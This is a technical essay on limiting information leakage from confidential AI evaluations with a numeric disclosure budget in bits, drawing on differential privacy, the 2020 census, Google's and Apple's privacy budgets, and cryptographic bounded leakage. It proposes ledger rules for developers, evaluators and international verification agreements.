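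for one record: log2 ( v × e^ε / (v − 1 + e^ε) )

for all the records together: u × log2 ( v × e^ε / (v − 1 + e^ε) )

The bound for one record applies even to an observer who knows all the others. If the secret is a yes/no fact about question 40 and ε is 0.1, the record leaks at most 0.07 bits, and an observer who started with even odds guesses correctly at most 52.5 percent of the time. The leakage never exceeds 1.44 × ε bits, or 0.14 bits when ε is 0.1, however many values the record can take.

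For the whole test, the bound is much less helpful. With 10,000 yes/no records and the same ε, it allows 703 bits. Both bounds are tight, meaning that some release reaches each of them, but a release that leaks 703 bits needs at least 2^703 possible values. A score on 10,000 questions has only 10,001 possible values, so counting them gives a limit of 13.3 bits, and accounting for the noise lowers it to about 9. The count gives no useful protection to a single yes/no fact, but the parties can use the ε bound for individual questions and the counting limit for the whole test.

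A limit on leakage does not imply a limit on ε. The 2010 paper by Alvim and colleagues describes channels whose capacity approaches zero while ε grows without bound. In an extreme case, a secret has 100 possible values and each release gives one of the 99 wrong ones at random. One release raises the chance of guessing the secret only from 1/100 to 1/99, a leak of 0.015 bits, but ε is infinite because the release can never give the true value. The infinite ε is a justified warning if the enclave repeats such releases, since after about 513 on average they will have given every wrong value, which leaves only the true one. Ordinary grades without noise have no finite ε either, because each grade is fully determined by the answers and replacing one question can change it from 2 to 3.

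### When the secret is a whole model

Differential privacy fits poorly on the model side, where the only record is the model itself. Protecting that record would mean releasing nearly the same results for any two models, however much they differed. Alvim and colleagues' 2011 paper also gives an upper limit on the accuracy of a differentially private answer. For a pass/fail result, when safe and dangerous models are equally common, such an answer is correct with probability at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

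| ε | Lowest possible rate of wrong results | Leakage at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 0.07 bits |
| 1 | 26.9% | 0.55 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 0.82 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.99 |

With ε = 0.1, the test is little better than chance. The same ε has almost no effect on accuracy when it protects individual questions. A model that scores one percentage point above the pass mark on 10,000 questions has a margin of 100 questions, and noise with an average size of 10 would make it fail about once in 44,000 runs.

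Differential privacy also gives little protection to facts about many questions at once. The factor for a change to d questions is e^(dε), so with ε = 0.1 it is about 20 for 30 questions and about 5 × 10^21 for 500. A developer whose model answers only the virus questions correctly would still learn roughly how many there are. Wang and colleagues give the example of an average, where random noise can hide each person's value while leaving the average of a large data set almost unchanged.

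Wang and colleagues' own measure, statistic maximal leakage, is the largest leakage under any prior about one secret that the parties name in advance. It never exceeds min-capacity or the logarithm of the number of values the secret can take. Limits on the leakage in each round can be added to limit the total, even when the rounds are adaptive. If the parties worry only about how many of 1,000 questions concern viruses, releasing a separate mark for every question counts as at most log2(1,001), or about 10 bits, instead of 1,000. The measure gives no guarantee about secrets they did not name. It can be calculated efficiently when the release involves no randomness. For noisy releases, Wang and colleagues prove that the calculation is NP-hard in general, although approximate methods exist.

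## Numeric disclosure limits that have been tried in practice

The ceilings for each round add up to a total, but someone still has to decide how large a total is acceptable. The US Census Bureau and Apple have run systems with numeric limits on disclosure, and Google proposed one for its browser. Cryptographers also design systems around a fixed limit on leaked bits, which they derive from a proof.

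### The 2020 US census

The Census Bureau must by law keep individual answers confidential, but states need detailed counts to redraw voting districts. For the 2020 census, the Bureau added random noise to most counts and limited the total disclosure with ε, the parameter of differential privacy. The Bureau's Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee set this limit, called the privacy-loss budget.

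For a 2018 test, the committee chose an ε of 0.25, and the Census Bureau warned users that the data might not be accurate enough for anything except testing. The Bureau then applied the new method to the 2010 census and published the results as trial data so that users could compare them with the original figures. The Census Bureau's *Memorandum 2019.25* left the real value of ε to be decided later.

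| Data | ε for people | ε for housing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 test | | | 0.25 |
| Trial data, October 2019 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Trial data, April 2021 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 12.2 |
| Final redistricting data, June 2021 | 17.14 | 2.47 | 19.61 |

The April 2021 figure was set to meet an accuracy target. *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues, 2022) reports that the share of an area's largest racial or ethnic group could be off by at most 5 percentage points in at least 95 percent of areas. Staff searched for the smallest budget that met this target at each level of geography, then raised the budgets together until the whole system met it. The Census Bureau's *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021) reports that this took more than 600 trial runs. The committee generally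 asked for the smallest ε that made the data usable, so the number depended on what users needed, and the target did not refer to any harm a respondent might suffer.

Users who examined the April data still complained about the statistics for tribal areas, small towns, race and ethnicity, and the share of homes that were occupied (Census Bureau, 2021). The committee responded by changing the algorithm and raising the total ε to 19.61. Because ε is an exponent, the increase made the guaranteed limit on how much one record can change the probability of a result about 1,650 times as large. The committee refused some requests, including one for nearly perfect counts in every census block, the smallest area the Bureau reports on.

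News Center Maine quoted the demographer Steven Ruggles as saying that "the inventors of differential privacy regard such a high epsilon as pointless". The leakage formula for a single record supports him if we look only at the total ε of 17.14, at which almost the full bit of a yes/no fact about one person could leak. But this is a worst case over all the tables together, and the protection of a particular fact also depends on how the Census Bureau divided the budget.

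The Bureau kept its accounts in a related unit, ρ, which suits the kind of noise it used and gives a tighter total over many results. One standard conversion is:

ε = ρ + 2 × √( ρ × ln(1/δ) )

Here δ is an upper bound on the probability that the ε guarantee fails, and the Bureau set it to one in ten billion. The table below shows ρ for data about people, calculated from the shares Abowd and colleagues report.

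| Level of geography | April 2021 | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Nation | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| State | 0.16 | 0.90 |
| County | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Tract (a neighbourhood) | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| Block group | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Block | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| *Total* | 1.05 | 2.56 |

The total privacy-loss budget more than doubled, while the amount allocated to census blocks fell by four-fifths. Converted to ε, the block allocation alone fell from 7.5 to 3.2. Abowd and colleagues explain that this allocation has the most influence on how well the system hides where a person lives, so that information became better protected even as the total rose.

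The total also depends on the method of accounting, even when the noise is identical. Adding the April figures for people and housing gives 12.2, but adding the two values of ρ before converting gives 11.14. For the final data about people, the Bureau's figure is 17.14, while *Assessing Statistical Disclosure Risk for Differentially Private, Hierarchical Count Data* (2022) gives 17.91 for the same ρ of 2.56.

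The budget did not cover state population totals, which the Constitution requires to be exact, or the number of housing units in each block, which the Bureau also published exactly. *A Refreshment Stirred, Not Shaken* (Bailie, Gong and Meng, 2025) likens comparing budgets that exempt different counts to comparing the face values of different currencies. According to the paper, if the Bureau had protected the 2020 data by swapping households between places, much as it did in 2010, the nominal budget would have been smaller, but the Bureau would have released many more counts exactly.

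Choosing the budget can itself leak information. Settings tuned on the 2020 answers would have revealed something about those answers, so staff used the 2010 census instead. The Bureau did not fully avoid using the 2020 answers, because reviewers at the end compared the protected file with the confidential one and could have reported errors they found unacceptable. They reported none for the redistricting data.

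The budget of 19.61 covered only that first release. For the next large file, on age, households and housing, staff again looked for the smallest budget that would meet accuracy targets, according to *Disclosure Avoidance for the 2020 Census Demographic and Housing Characteristics File* (2023). In October 2022, after another round of comments, the committee approved small additions to the budget. The Census Bureau said that settings already fixed for the redistricting data limited some of the improvements users wanted.

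The Department of Commerce, the Bureau's parent department, ended the approach in 2026. Its order *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), effective from 4 June, bans added noise in every statistical product the Bureau publishes. The Bureau must use coarser figures where it can and may withhold figures only as a last resort. A department spokesperson told NPR that indiscriminate use of noise had undermined confidence in the data but did not respond to a request for examples, according to Montana Public Radio's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026). The order sets no limit on how much the coarser figures may reveal together.

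For a few AI grades, rounding often works at least as well as noise. A census is harder to protect by rounding because it publishes so many related figures, which an observer can combine. The second 2020 census file alone contains more than 7.5 billion statistics. Salil Vadhan, a computer scientist who advised the Census Bureau, told Talking Points Memo (*Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*) that people can often undo coarsening and suppression. Damien Desfontaines, a privacy researcher, argues in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that the trade-off between privacy and accuracy remains after a ban on noise. According to the Association of Public Data Users' *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026), even critics of the 2020 method are worried about the order.

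The Bureau has since had trouble publishing on time, and officials conceded in August that they could no longer release some data they used to publish. Talking Points Memo's *A Critical Census Bureau Survey Is in Limbo* reports that one-year results from the American Community Survey, a large annual survey, came out six weeks late. On 4 December the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working to release the five-year results in January 2027. The former chief scientist John Abowd told NPR that the Bureau would have to completely redesign its plans for the 2030 redistricting data.

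### Google's budget for websites

Browser fingerprinting lets websites recognise a returning visitor without cookies by combining details of their browser, such as screen size, fonts and add-ons. Identifying one person among eight billion takes about 33 bits of information, so a browser could in principle prevent this by limiting each site to far fewer bits.

In Google's proposal, *Combating Fingerprinting with a Privacy Budget*, the browser would estimate how many identifying bits each feature reveals and keep a running total for each site. Snyder and Livshits explain in *Brave, Fingerprinting, and Privacy Budgets* that a site could use partly identifying features up to a threshold, after which the browser would block further access to them. The browser's maker would set the limit, and each site would choose which features to use within it.

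In September 2021, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, published a critique titled *Technical Comments on Privacy Budget* (Rescorla, 2021). Rescorla argues that it is hard to estimate how much one feature reveals and even harder for a combination. Suppose two features each have eight equally common values. Together they reveal 6 bits if unrelated, but only 3 if one determines the other. Real features can fall anywhere in between, and a browser that assumes the wrong relationship will either block harmless sites or let trackers through.

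A budget based on averages would also share a weakness of Shannon entropy, which can be low even when a few users reveal a lot. Suppose a setting is the same for 99 percent of users, and the other 1 percent are spread evenly over 10,000 rare values. The setting reveals about 0.2 bits on average, so the budget would barely count it, but each rare value belongs to only one user in a million and reveals about 20 bits. Counting the maximum entropy for 10,001 possible values, 13.3 bits, against every site's budget would be safer but would quickly use up any reasonable allowance.

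Rescorla also expected the limit to break websites unpredictably. For example, an advertisement might use up a page's allowance, leaving the page unable to read the screen size it needs to display a video. Mozilla's *Analysis of Google's Privacy Budget Proposal* gave a shorter public account of the objections in October 2021.

The project's page now lists the proposal as inactive, and its owner archived it on 29 January 2024. Fingerprinting remains a concern. Georgetown Law's *Digital Fingerprinting* (2026) notes that Google has also reversed its plan to remove third-party cookies from Chrome.

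### Apple's daily allowance

In 2016 Apple began collecting data about how people used their devices, including which emoji they typed. The device added noise to each record before sending it, so that Apple would not see the true value. Apple said it restricted the number of submissions but did not publish the limits. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017) worked out the limits in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* by examining Apple's code and configuration files and by changing settings to see what happened.

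| Data | ε per record | Records added to the allowance each day | Daily ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Links into apps | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Emoji | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Search hints | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *Total* | | | 16 |

The true daily figure was 6 on Macs, because the feature for links did not yet work there. It was 14 on the iPhone software that Tang and colleagues examined.

Each record had an ε within the range that researchers normally use. But the allowance renewed every day, and nothing limited the total over a device's lifetime. At an ε of 16 a day, the permitted total reaches 5,840 after a year. Unused allowance also carried over, so someone who typed no emoji for 20 days could then send 20 emoji records over two days.

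Suppose a device reported the same yes/no fact every day with fresh noise and an ε of 1. An observer who started at even odds would guess the fact correctly 73 percent of the time from one report. An observer who could link 31 daily reports and take the majority answer would be right more than 99 percent of the time. Apple did not attach user or device identifiers to the reports, which makes linking them harder. Tang and colleagues left open how much protection that provides.

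Apple's running balance counted records instead of ε. Submitting a new word or an emoji reduced the balance by one, although the word had twice the ε. Software on the device enforced the balance, but anyone with full administrative access to a Mac could change it. Tang and colleagues also saw the balance jump twice in six months and did not find out why.

Apple could raise the limits without telling anyone. A test version of its next phone software raised the permitted daily privacy loss by at least 29. Tang and colleagues asked Apple to publish its settings and let users control them. Their figures are for software from 2016 and 2017, and Apple may have changed its limits since.

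### Bounded leakage in cryptography

In the bounded-leakage model, a system must stay secure after an attacker receives answers totaling up to b bits about its secret key. The attacker may ask any question about the key that a computer can feasibly answer, and may choose each question after seeing earlier answers. The designer proves how large b can be.

A simple example is a digital lock whose owner picks a random 1,024-bit key and publishes the key's hash, a 256-bit fingerprint. The lock opens for anyone who supplies a string with that hash. Suppose nobody can feasibly find two different strings with the same hash, which is a standard assumption about good hash functions.

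An attacker who opens the lock must supply either the owner's key or another string with the same hash. If the attacker could often find another string, anyone could use the attack to break the hash function. They would generate a key themselves, answer the attacker's questions about it, and end up with two strings that have the same hash. The assumption rules this out. The attacker's remaining option is to guess the key itself, which initially succeeds with probability 2^−1,024. The published hash and the leaked bits can multiply that probability by at most 2^(256 + b), so:

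chance of opening the lock ≤ 2^(256 + b − 1,024) + chance of finding two strings with the same hash

If the designer wants the first term to be at most 2^−128, a 1,024-bit key allows b to be as large as 1,024 − 256 − 128 = 640 bits. A 2,048-bit key raises this limit to 1,664 bits. Once the designer has chosen the key length and the acceptable risk, those choices determine the limit.

The proof doesn't show that a real lock leaks fewer than 640 bits. Engineers have to establish that separately, or replace the key before the leakage can reach the limit. Designers can also make the key longer so that it can leak more bits and still be secure. This doesn't work for a fact such as whether a model is dangerous, because that fact contains 1 bit however the parties store it.

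For confidential tests, the closer equivalent is Esposito and colleagues' limit on how much can leak before scores become unreliable. As with the lock, the parties can derive the number once they specify the failure they want to prevent.

### Why some limits failed

| Case | Unit | Who set the limit | How it was divided | Response to demand for more | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 census | ε, with accounts in ρ | A Bureau committee | By table and level of geography | Raised from 12.2 to 19.61, then extended for the next file | Department banned noise in 2026 |
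| Google's proposal | Identifying bits | The browser's maker | Separately for each site | Browser would block features | Inactive, archived in 2024 |
| Apple, 2016–17 | Records per day, each with its own ε | Apple | By type of data | Renewed daily, higher in a test version | No lifetime limit |
| Bounded leakage | Bits about a key | The designer, by proof | Attacker chooses the questions | Longer key | Holds if the assumptions do and actual leakage stays below b |

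The census privacy budget probably rose mainly because no one had agreed on what harm a larger budget would do. Data users could point to a tribal area or a town whose count was wrong, and staff could calculate how much extra budget would fix it. No one had a similar way to show what would happen to respondents if ε rose from 12.2 to 19.61. However, once the committee had approved a figure for the redistricting data, the Bureau kept to it and turned down some requests. The later ban came instead from the department's objection to the noise itself.

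Google used bits as its unit, a natural choice because identifying a person requires a certain number of them. But those bits were hard to measure across millions of changing websites with overlapping features. An AI evaluation that releases three grades mostly avoids this problem, because the parties only have to count the possible releases.

Apple's accounting failed because its software could enforce the daily limit on privacy loss while the total loss grew for as long as the device stayed in use. Resetting the count for each new model version has the same weakness.

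These cases are only partial precedents for a disclosure limit between rivals. The Census Bureau and Apple could each raise their own limits without the consent of the people whose data they held. A developer and an evaluator would each have a secret to protect, and either could refuse to continue. Their limit is therefore less likely to rise steadily, as the census budget did, but they are more likely to reach a deadlock because neither has a committee that can decide for both.

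Rivals must also be able to check the count. The Bureau published its settings, so outside researchers could recalculate its ε and argue about the result. Apple's users had to trust a limit that Tang and colleagues could find only by reverse-engineering the software.

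## How two parties could agree on a total disclosure budget

Researchers who study international agreements on AI have had to consider what a sealed test should release. A state that lets a rival test its models wants the rival to learn only that the state is keeping the agreement. A developer and an evaluator could borrow much from these researchers' proposals, but where the proposals discuss outputs, they limit individual answers and do not quantify the total disclosure.

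### What existing proposals let out of the enclave

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe enclaves that run only code both states have approved and give neither state access to the other's sensitive data. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider how a state can be sure that test questions it cannot read will not extract more than they should. They argue that a program that can output only a pass or a fail has little bandwidth for extracting anything else. For tests on a separate, jointly guarded cluster of computers, they suggest that the tested state monitor outgoing traffic to check that only the expected amount of information leaves. If the state can predict some of the results, it can check the content of the traffic as well as the amount, which leaves even less room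 for hidden messages.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose letting human assessors examine a model inside a data centre that both states guard. For each judgment, an assessor could send out one bit indicating whether the model complies. The paper leaves the method of sending the bit to future work, but mentions flags that observers could watch from far outside the building.

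The same report explains why limiting each answer isn't enough. An evaluator could write a test for whether a developer's code uses a particular algorithm. One such test reveals little, but a suite of them could reveal a good deal about the code. At one bit per result, 200 results can leak 200 bits. In another example, one state declares the layout of its power grid, a second state supplies its own estimates, and a secure computation uses both to look for undeclared data centres. The second state could choose its estimates so that the answers reveal where the large power loads are. The first state could learn from the same answers how much the second state's intelligence services know.

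*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware that could confirm that a training run used fewer than a set number of arithmetic operations, or that a model scored below a set mark, without disclosing the exact figure. The threshold has to stay fixed, because a rival who could keep testing new thresholds could close in on the exact figure by halving the possible range each time.

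Any limit also holds only if nothing leaves the enclave by another route. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway for data centres that would remove hidden signals in timing, analogue effects and the headers of network messages. A less obvious route is the signature that proves a result is genuine. *Verification Across Intellectual Property Boundaries* describes a trusted program that inspects a supplier's secret source code for a customer. The supplier blocks all the program's output except the signed verdict, but signing uses random numbers, and the program could hide parts of the code in them. The program therefore has to commit to its random numbers before it sees the code. An enclave that signs its grades needs a similar rule, because otherwise there could be far more than 64 possible releases.

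### The terms of an agreement

The parties first have to list the secrets they want to protect and the observers who might learn them. If the enclave publishes its grades, the observers must include rivals. Each pair of secret and observer needs its own limit on total disclosure.

Bits of min-capacity are a practical unit because the parties can calculate a ceiling by counting the possible releases. Each party can then work out its total from a failure it wants to prevent. The figures below are invented, but the method would work with other figures.

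| Secret | Observer | Failure to prevent | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about the developer's models | Evaluator | The chance of guessing a one-in-a-million fact rises above 1 in 100 | 13.3 bits |
| Facts about the hidden questions | Developer | A score on 6,000 questions has more than a 0.1 percent chance of being off by over 5 points | 32 bits |

The 13.3 bits are the base-2 logarithm of 10,000, the factor between 1 in a million and 1 in 100. The 32 bits come from the formula for how much leakage a test can withstand. For an evaluator who starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance, the same 13.3 bits could be enough to reach certainty.

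Splitting a total evenly among the rounds may waste part of it. Over twelve rounds, 32 bits come to about 2.7 bits a round, which is enough for one grade from 1 to 4 but not for two. The parties can usually learn more if they agree on one release rule for the whole series and count all the sequences of results it could produce against the total at once.

For every run, the ledger would record the model's fingerprint, the release rule, the charge and the remaining balance for each secret. The enclave would calculate the charge before starting and refuse any run that would exceed a ceiling. It would deduct the charge even if the run later failed, because an error code also releases information. Both parties would sign each new balance, and the enclave would accept only the latest one. Otherwise, whoever operated the machine could restart it from an old copy with a higher balance.

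### Filters and odometers

Privacy researchers have studied when such a ledger gives a valid guarantee. Earlier theorems on adding up ε, the parameter of differential privacy, let an analyst choose each question after seeing the previous answers. But *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) points out that these theorems require the analyst to fix the number of questions and the ε of each one in advance. In its example, an analyst keeps asking questions until some noisy answer exceeds a threshold. Nobody can state a total ε beforehand, because the questions might go on for a very long time.

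Rogers and colleagues define two tools for this situation. A privacy filter starts with a budget and determines before each analysis whether to continue or halt. A privacy odometer needs no budget and reports an upper bound on the loss so far after each analysis. They prove that adding up the ε values gives a valid filter and a valid odometer, even if the analyst chooses each ε along the way. *DDUO* (2021), which describes a system for tracking privacy loss while a program runs, notes that under simple addition, choosing ε this way does not loosen the bound on total loss.

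The parties can also use a sharper rule for adding up ε. For 100 analyses with an ε of 0.1 each, simple addition gives 10, while the sharper rule gives about 6.3 if the parties accept a one-in-a-million chance that the guarantee fails. Rogers and colleagues show that an analyst who chooses the ε values along the way can't apply the sharper formula directly. A filter can still get almost the same result, with somewhat worse constants. An odometer sometimes has to report a larger total, although the extra factor grows extremely slowly with the size of the data set.

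These theorems are about ε, so a ledger in bits needs its own proof. Suppose r bits remain after some series of releases, and the next run has a ceiling of k bits, where k is no more than r. By the same multiplication that gave the additive rule, the column maxima for everything that could still happen add up to at most:

2^k × 2^(r − k) = 2^r

Induction backwards from the last possible round shows that the whole series leaks no more than the original budget. The parties may choose k after seeing earlier grades, as long as the remaining budget never goes below zero. With 6 bits, for example, they could release one grade from 1 to 4, then use the other 4 bits for either two more grades or four yes/no answers. Either way, there are at most 4 × 16 = 64 complete histories. The filter therefore also works for min-capacity, with no chance of failure. Its refusals reveal nothing new, because they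 depend only on deductions that both parties already know.

The odometer is harder to adapt. Suppose an evaluator wants to know which of 1,000 equally likely training methods a developer uses. It tests for one method per round and stops when the answer is yes. If the first test succeeds, the ledger records only 1 bit, but the evaluator knows which method the developer uses. Min-capacity limits an average over all possible outcomes, so a low reading doesn't prove that this particular series of tests revealed little.

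An odometer in bits needs a safety margin. If the parties accept a probability δ of being wrong, the observer's chance of a correct guess stays within this limit at every round:

chance after t bits ≤ chance before × 2^t / δ

This is because the observer's chance, divided by 2^t, cannot rise on average from one round to the next, so the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. For δ = 1 percent, the margin is log2(100), or 6.6 bits, half of the model-side budget above. Two parties who can agree on a total beforehand are better off with a filter.

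Min-capacity has no general equivalent of the sharper rule. An evaluator who can move the pass mark can extract a full bit from almost every answer, so any rule that always gave a lower total than addition would be wrong in that case. The parties can get a lower total only by restricting what the enclave releases.

### The ledger for three areas and twelve versions

The table below applies both ceilings to four release rules. The last two columns show how many versions the enclave could grade before it had to stop.

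| What the enclave releases in each area | Histories in one area, twelve versions | Total for three areas | Versions within 13.3 bits | Versions within 32 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every grade | 16,777,216 | 72 bits | 2 | 5 |
| Only the highest grade so far | 455 | 26.5 | 3 | 19 |
| Only the versions that first reach levels 3 and 4 | 91 | 19.5 | 5 | 55 |
| Only the version that first reaches level 3 | 13 | 11.1 | 20 | over 1,600 |

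With a single agreed level, the crossing can happen at any of the twelve versions or not at all, so each area has thirteen possible histories. Three areas together have 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 possible histories, which is 11.1 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 2,197). A chance of one in a million can then rise to at most 0.22 percent. Of the four rules, only this one keeps disclosure of the developer's secrets within its ceiling for all twelve versions.

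The parties should record the charge for a whole series before the first version, and they shouldn't reduce it later if no crossing occurs. An observer who hears of no crossing still learns that the models stayed below the level, and that outcome is already one of the thirteen histories.

The line of models discussed earlier received twelve cyber grades: 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 2, 3, 3, 2, 4, 3 and 4. If the enclave releases every grade, the evaluator can see that version 6 was less hazardous than version 5 and check whether a repair worked. Under the highest-grade rule, the evaluator sees the line reach 3 at version 5 and 4 at version 10, but never learns of the improvements in between. If the enclave reports only the first crossing of level 3, the evaluator learns about version 5 and nothing after that, even when version 10 reaches the most hazardous grade. If the agreed level were 4, the evaluator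 would learn about version 10 but would get no warning at version 5.

Reporting both crossings solves this problem but uses 19.5 bits, which exceeds the model-side ceiling. An alternative is a single alarm that goes off when any of the three areas first reaches the level. It leaks at most 3.7 bits over twelve versions, but the evaluator wouldn't know whether to call in experts on cyberattacks or on dangerous organisms.

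The enclave could also send each side different results. If the developer receives the highest grade so far and the evaluator receives only the first crossing of level 3, the disclosure is 26.5 bits on the test side and 11.1 bits on the model side, both within budget. The developer then knows more about the hazard than the evaluator, who has to rely on the developer to act when a model gets worse.

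### Terms that are harder to settle

Replacing the hidden questions can renew the test-side budget. If the evaluator draws the new questions independently from the same large pool, earlier releases reveal nothing about which ones it drew, so scores on them are as reliable as on a new test. Facts about the pool, such as how often it covers viruses, stay partly exposed. Replacing the questions doesn't renew the model-side budget, and it may increase the danger to the developer, because the evaluator can write new questions to probe whatever the old ones left unanswered about the model.

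Three evaluators with 13.3 bits each could learn up to 39.9 bits if they compared results. The developer therefore needs one ledger for each line of models, shared by everyone who tests it. In the running example, each evaluator could take one hazard area and receive only its first crossing, at 3.7 bits each, for a total of 11.1 bits. Developers who take the same hidden test can also combine what they learn about the questions, so the evaluator has to count what they all learn against one budget.

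A shared ledger creates a new dispute, because whoever tests first can use up the budget the others need. To avoid this, the parties would have to reserve shares in advance or run all the tests together and release one joint result.

A training method that is valuable today may be common knowledge in three years. Harack and colleagues suggest that an agreement could require developers to publish algorithms a few years after registering them, presuming that open models will have caught up by then. They also discuss agreements that delay verification of how a state uses its models, so that sensitive information goes out of date first. Delay makes a leak less valuable without reducing the number of bits leaked, but it also delays any warning.

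Parties can close an account once its secret is public or worthless. Automatically deleting charges after three years would repeat the mistake of Apple's daily budget renewal, because a method still in use needs protection no matter how long ago the evaluator learned about it.

The disclosure budget may run out while the parties still disagree about whether a model is safe, so their agreement has to specify what happens next. If it lets the developer release the model untested, the developer has a reason to submit trivial variants until the budget is gone. If it blocks release, a hostile evaluator can ask for detailed results early to use up the budget and stop the model from being released. A fixed schedule of versions and fixed rules for releasing results prevent both, because neither side can use up the budget faster.

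Keeping part of the budget in reserve also helps. Twelve versions under the single-crossing rule leave 2.2 of the 13.3 bits, enough for two yes/no answers in an emergency. After that, Harack and colleagues would bring in human assessors, who could examine the model in depth and report one bit. That bit would be easy to count, but the assessors' memories of what they saw couldn't be erased. Harack and colleagues consider banning assessors from working for any state or leading AI company for some years and, in extreme cases, having them live in an isolated facility, though they regard isolation as unworkable in most situations.

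Harack and colleagues also describe a way to put pressure on the developer being tested. Both sides encrypt a newly trained model with their own keys, so the developer can't use it until the evaluator hands over its key. A developer who has paid for a large training run then has a strong reason to resolve the question. This works only if the hardware can guarantee that the developer keeps no unencrypted copy.

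Harack and colleagues let a state decline any test that would expose secrets, but other states might take a refusal as a sign of guilt. A ledger gives an honest developer an innocent reason to refuse once its disclosure budget is used up. A dishonest developer could use the same excuse, which is another reason to fix the schedule in advance.

### Objections to a numeric budget

One objection is that testing under worst-case counting would have to stop long before a real observer had learned anything important. Twelve runs of the pass/fail test with 10 percent error would use up 10.2 of the 13.3 bits, although they reveal less than 1 bit about whether the model is safe.

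Releasing only a tally of the runs avoids much of this waste. Some waste will remain, because the parties can't rely on estimates of typical leakage when either side may have hidden code in the enclave. If a pessimistic count prevents a test, part of the harm falls on the public, and the ledger doesn't record it. The objection is therefore a good reason to choose restrictive release rules early, while there is still enough budget for all the versions.

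A second difficulty is that some bits matter more than others. Harack and colleagues imagine an evaluator whose secret questions test whether a country's military model recognises a particular camouflage pattern. The answer could expose a weakness in that country's defences, and a ceiling of 13.3 bits gives no protection because the answer is at most 1 bit. Ten bits about the model's favourite books would do less damage.

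The parties have to handle such facts by restricting the questions. Harack and colleagues suggest letting neutral third parties inspect private tests, running public checks on them, and swapping in openly developed questions to see whether a test still works as its owner declared. Each check raises the problem of who will verify the checkers, which Harack and colleagues do not claim to have solved. A numeric budget can still limit how much a test that doesn't work as declared reveals about facts that are hard to guess.

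The third objection is that customers can often learn much more from a model's written answers than from any grade, so a model-side ledger may protect very little once the model is on sale. That ledger is more useful before release, and for versions with their safeguards removed, which customers never see. Public access to the model doesn't expose the hidden questions, so the test-side ledger is still useful.

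The bound on what the grades reveal still holds after a model goes on sale, because it applies whatever an observer already knows. But the developer shouldn't treat the ledger as a record of everything outsiders have learned.

### Bits, money or a list

The parties could set a numerical limit on disclosure, measured in bits or in the value of the harm, or they could agree on a fixed list of permitted releases instead.

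Setting the budget in bits lets two parties who distrust each other agree on a limit without disclosing what their secrets are worth or what they already know. Hidden code cannot break that limit. The parties can also change the release rule partway through and know whether the total still holds.

A limit on harm is closer to what the parties care about than a limit in bits. Suppose a notice that a model has reached level 3 in cyber would cost the developer $200,000 in lost advantage, while a similar notice about autonomy would cost $5 million. Both kinds of notice leak at most 3.7 bits over twelve versions, so they count equally against a limit in bits. With additive leakage, the developer could accept the first and ask for compensation for the second. If the parties know the prior and the full table, the average increases in harm from each round also add up exactly to the total increase,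 so the amount charged to the budget doesn't grow faster than the harm.

In practice, the two parties rarely know either. A developer that expects compensation has a reason to exaggerate its losses, and a hidden trick can change the table after the parties have done the calculation. Valued harm is probably more useful to each party privately, for deciding which formats to accept, than as a term both must agree to.

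A fixed list might permit three crossing notices over twelve named versions, sent to two recipients at noon on agreed dates, and nothing else. Lawyers and officials could check compliance without knowing information theory. The list would have no total that one side could keep pushing to raise, as users of census data did. It is also close to the pass/fail results, fixed thresholds and one-bit judgments that the verification proposals already recommend.

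For a short series with a few grades, a fixed list seems the best main rule. It also implies a ceiling, since anyone can count the histories it permits. The count becomes important when somebody wants to change the list. Suppose that after version 6 the evaluator asks to hear about level 4 as well as level 3. This would raise the number of possible histories in each area from 13 to 70 and the total for three areas from 11.1 bits to 18.4. The developer can see, before agreeing, that the new list would exceed its ceiling of 13.3 bits.
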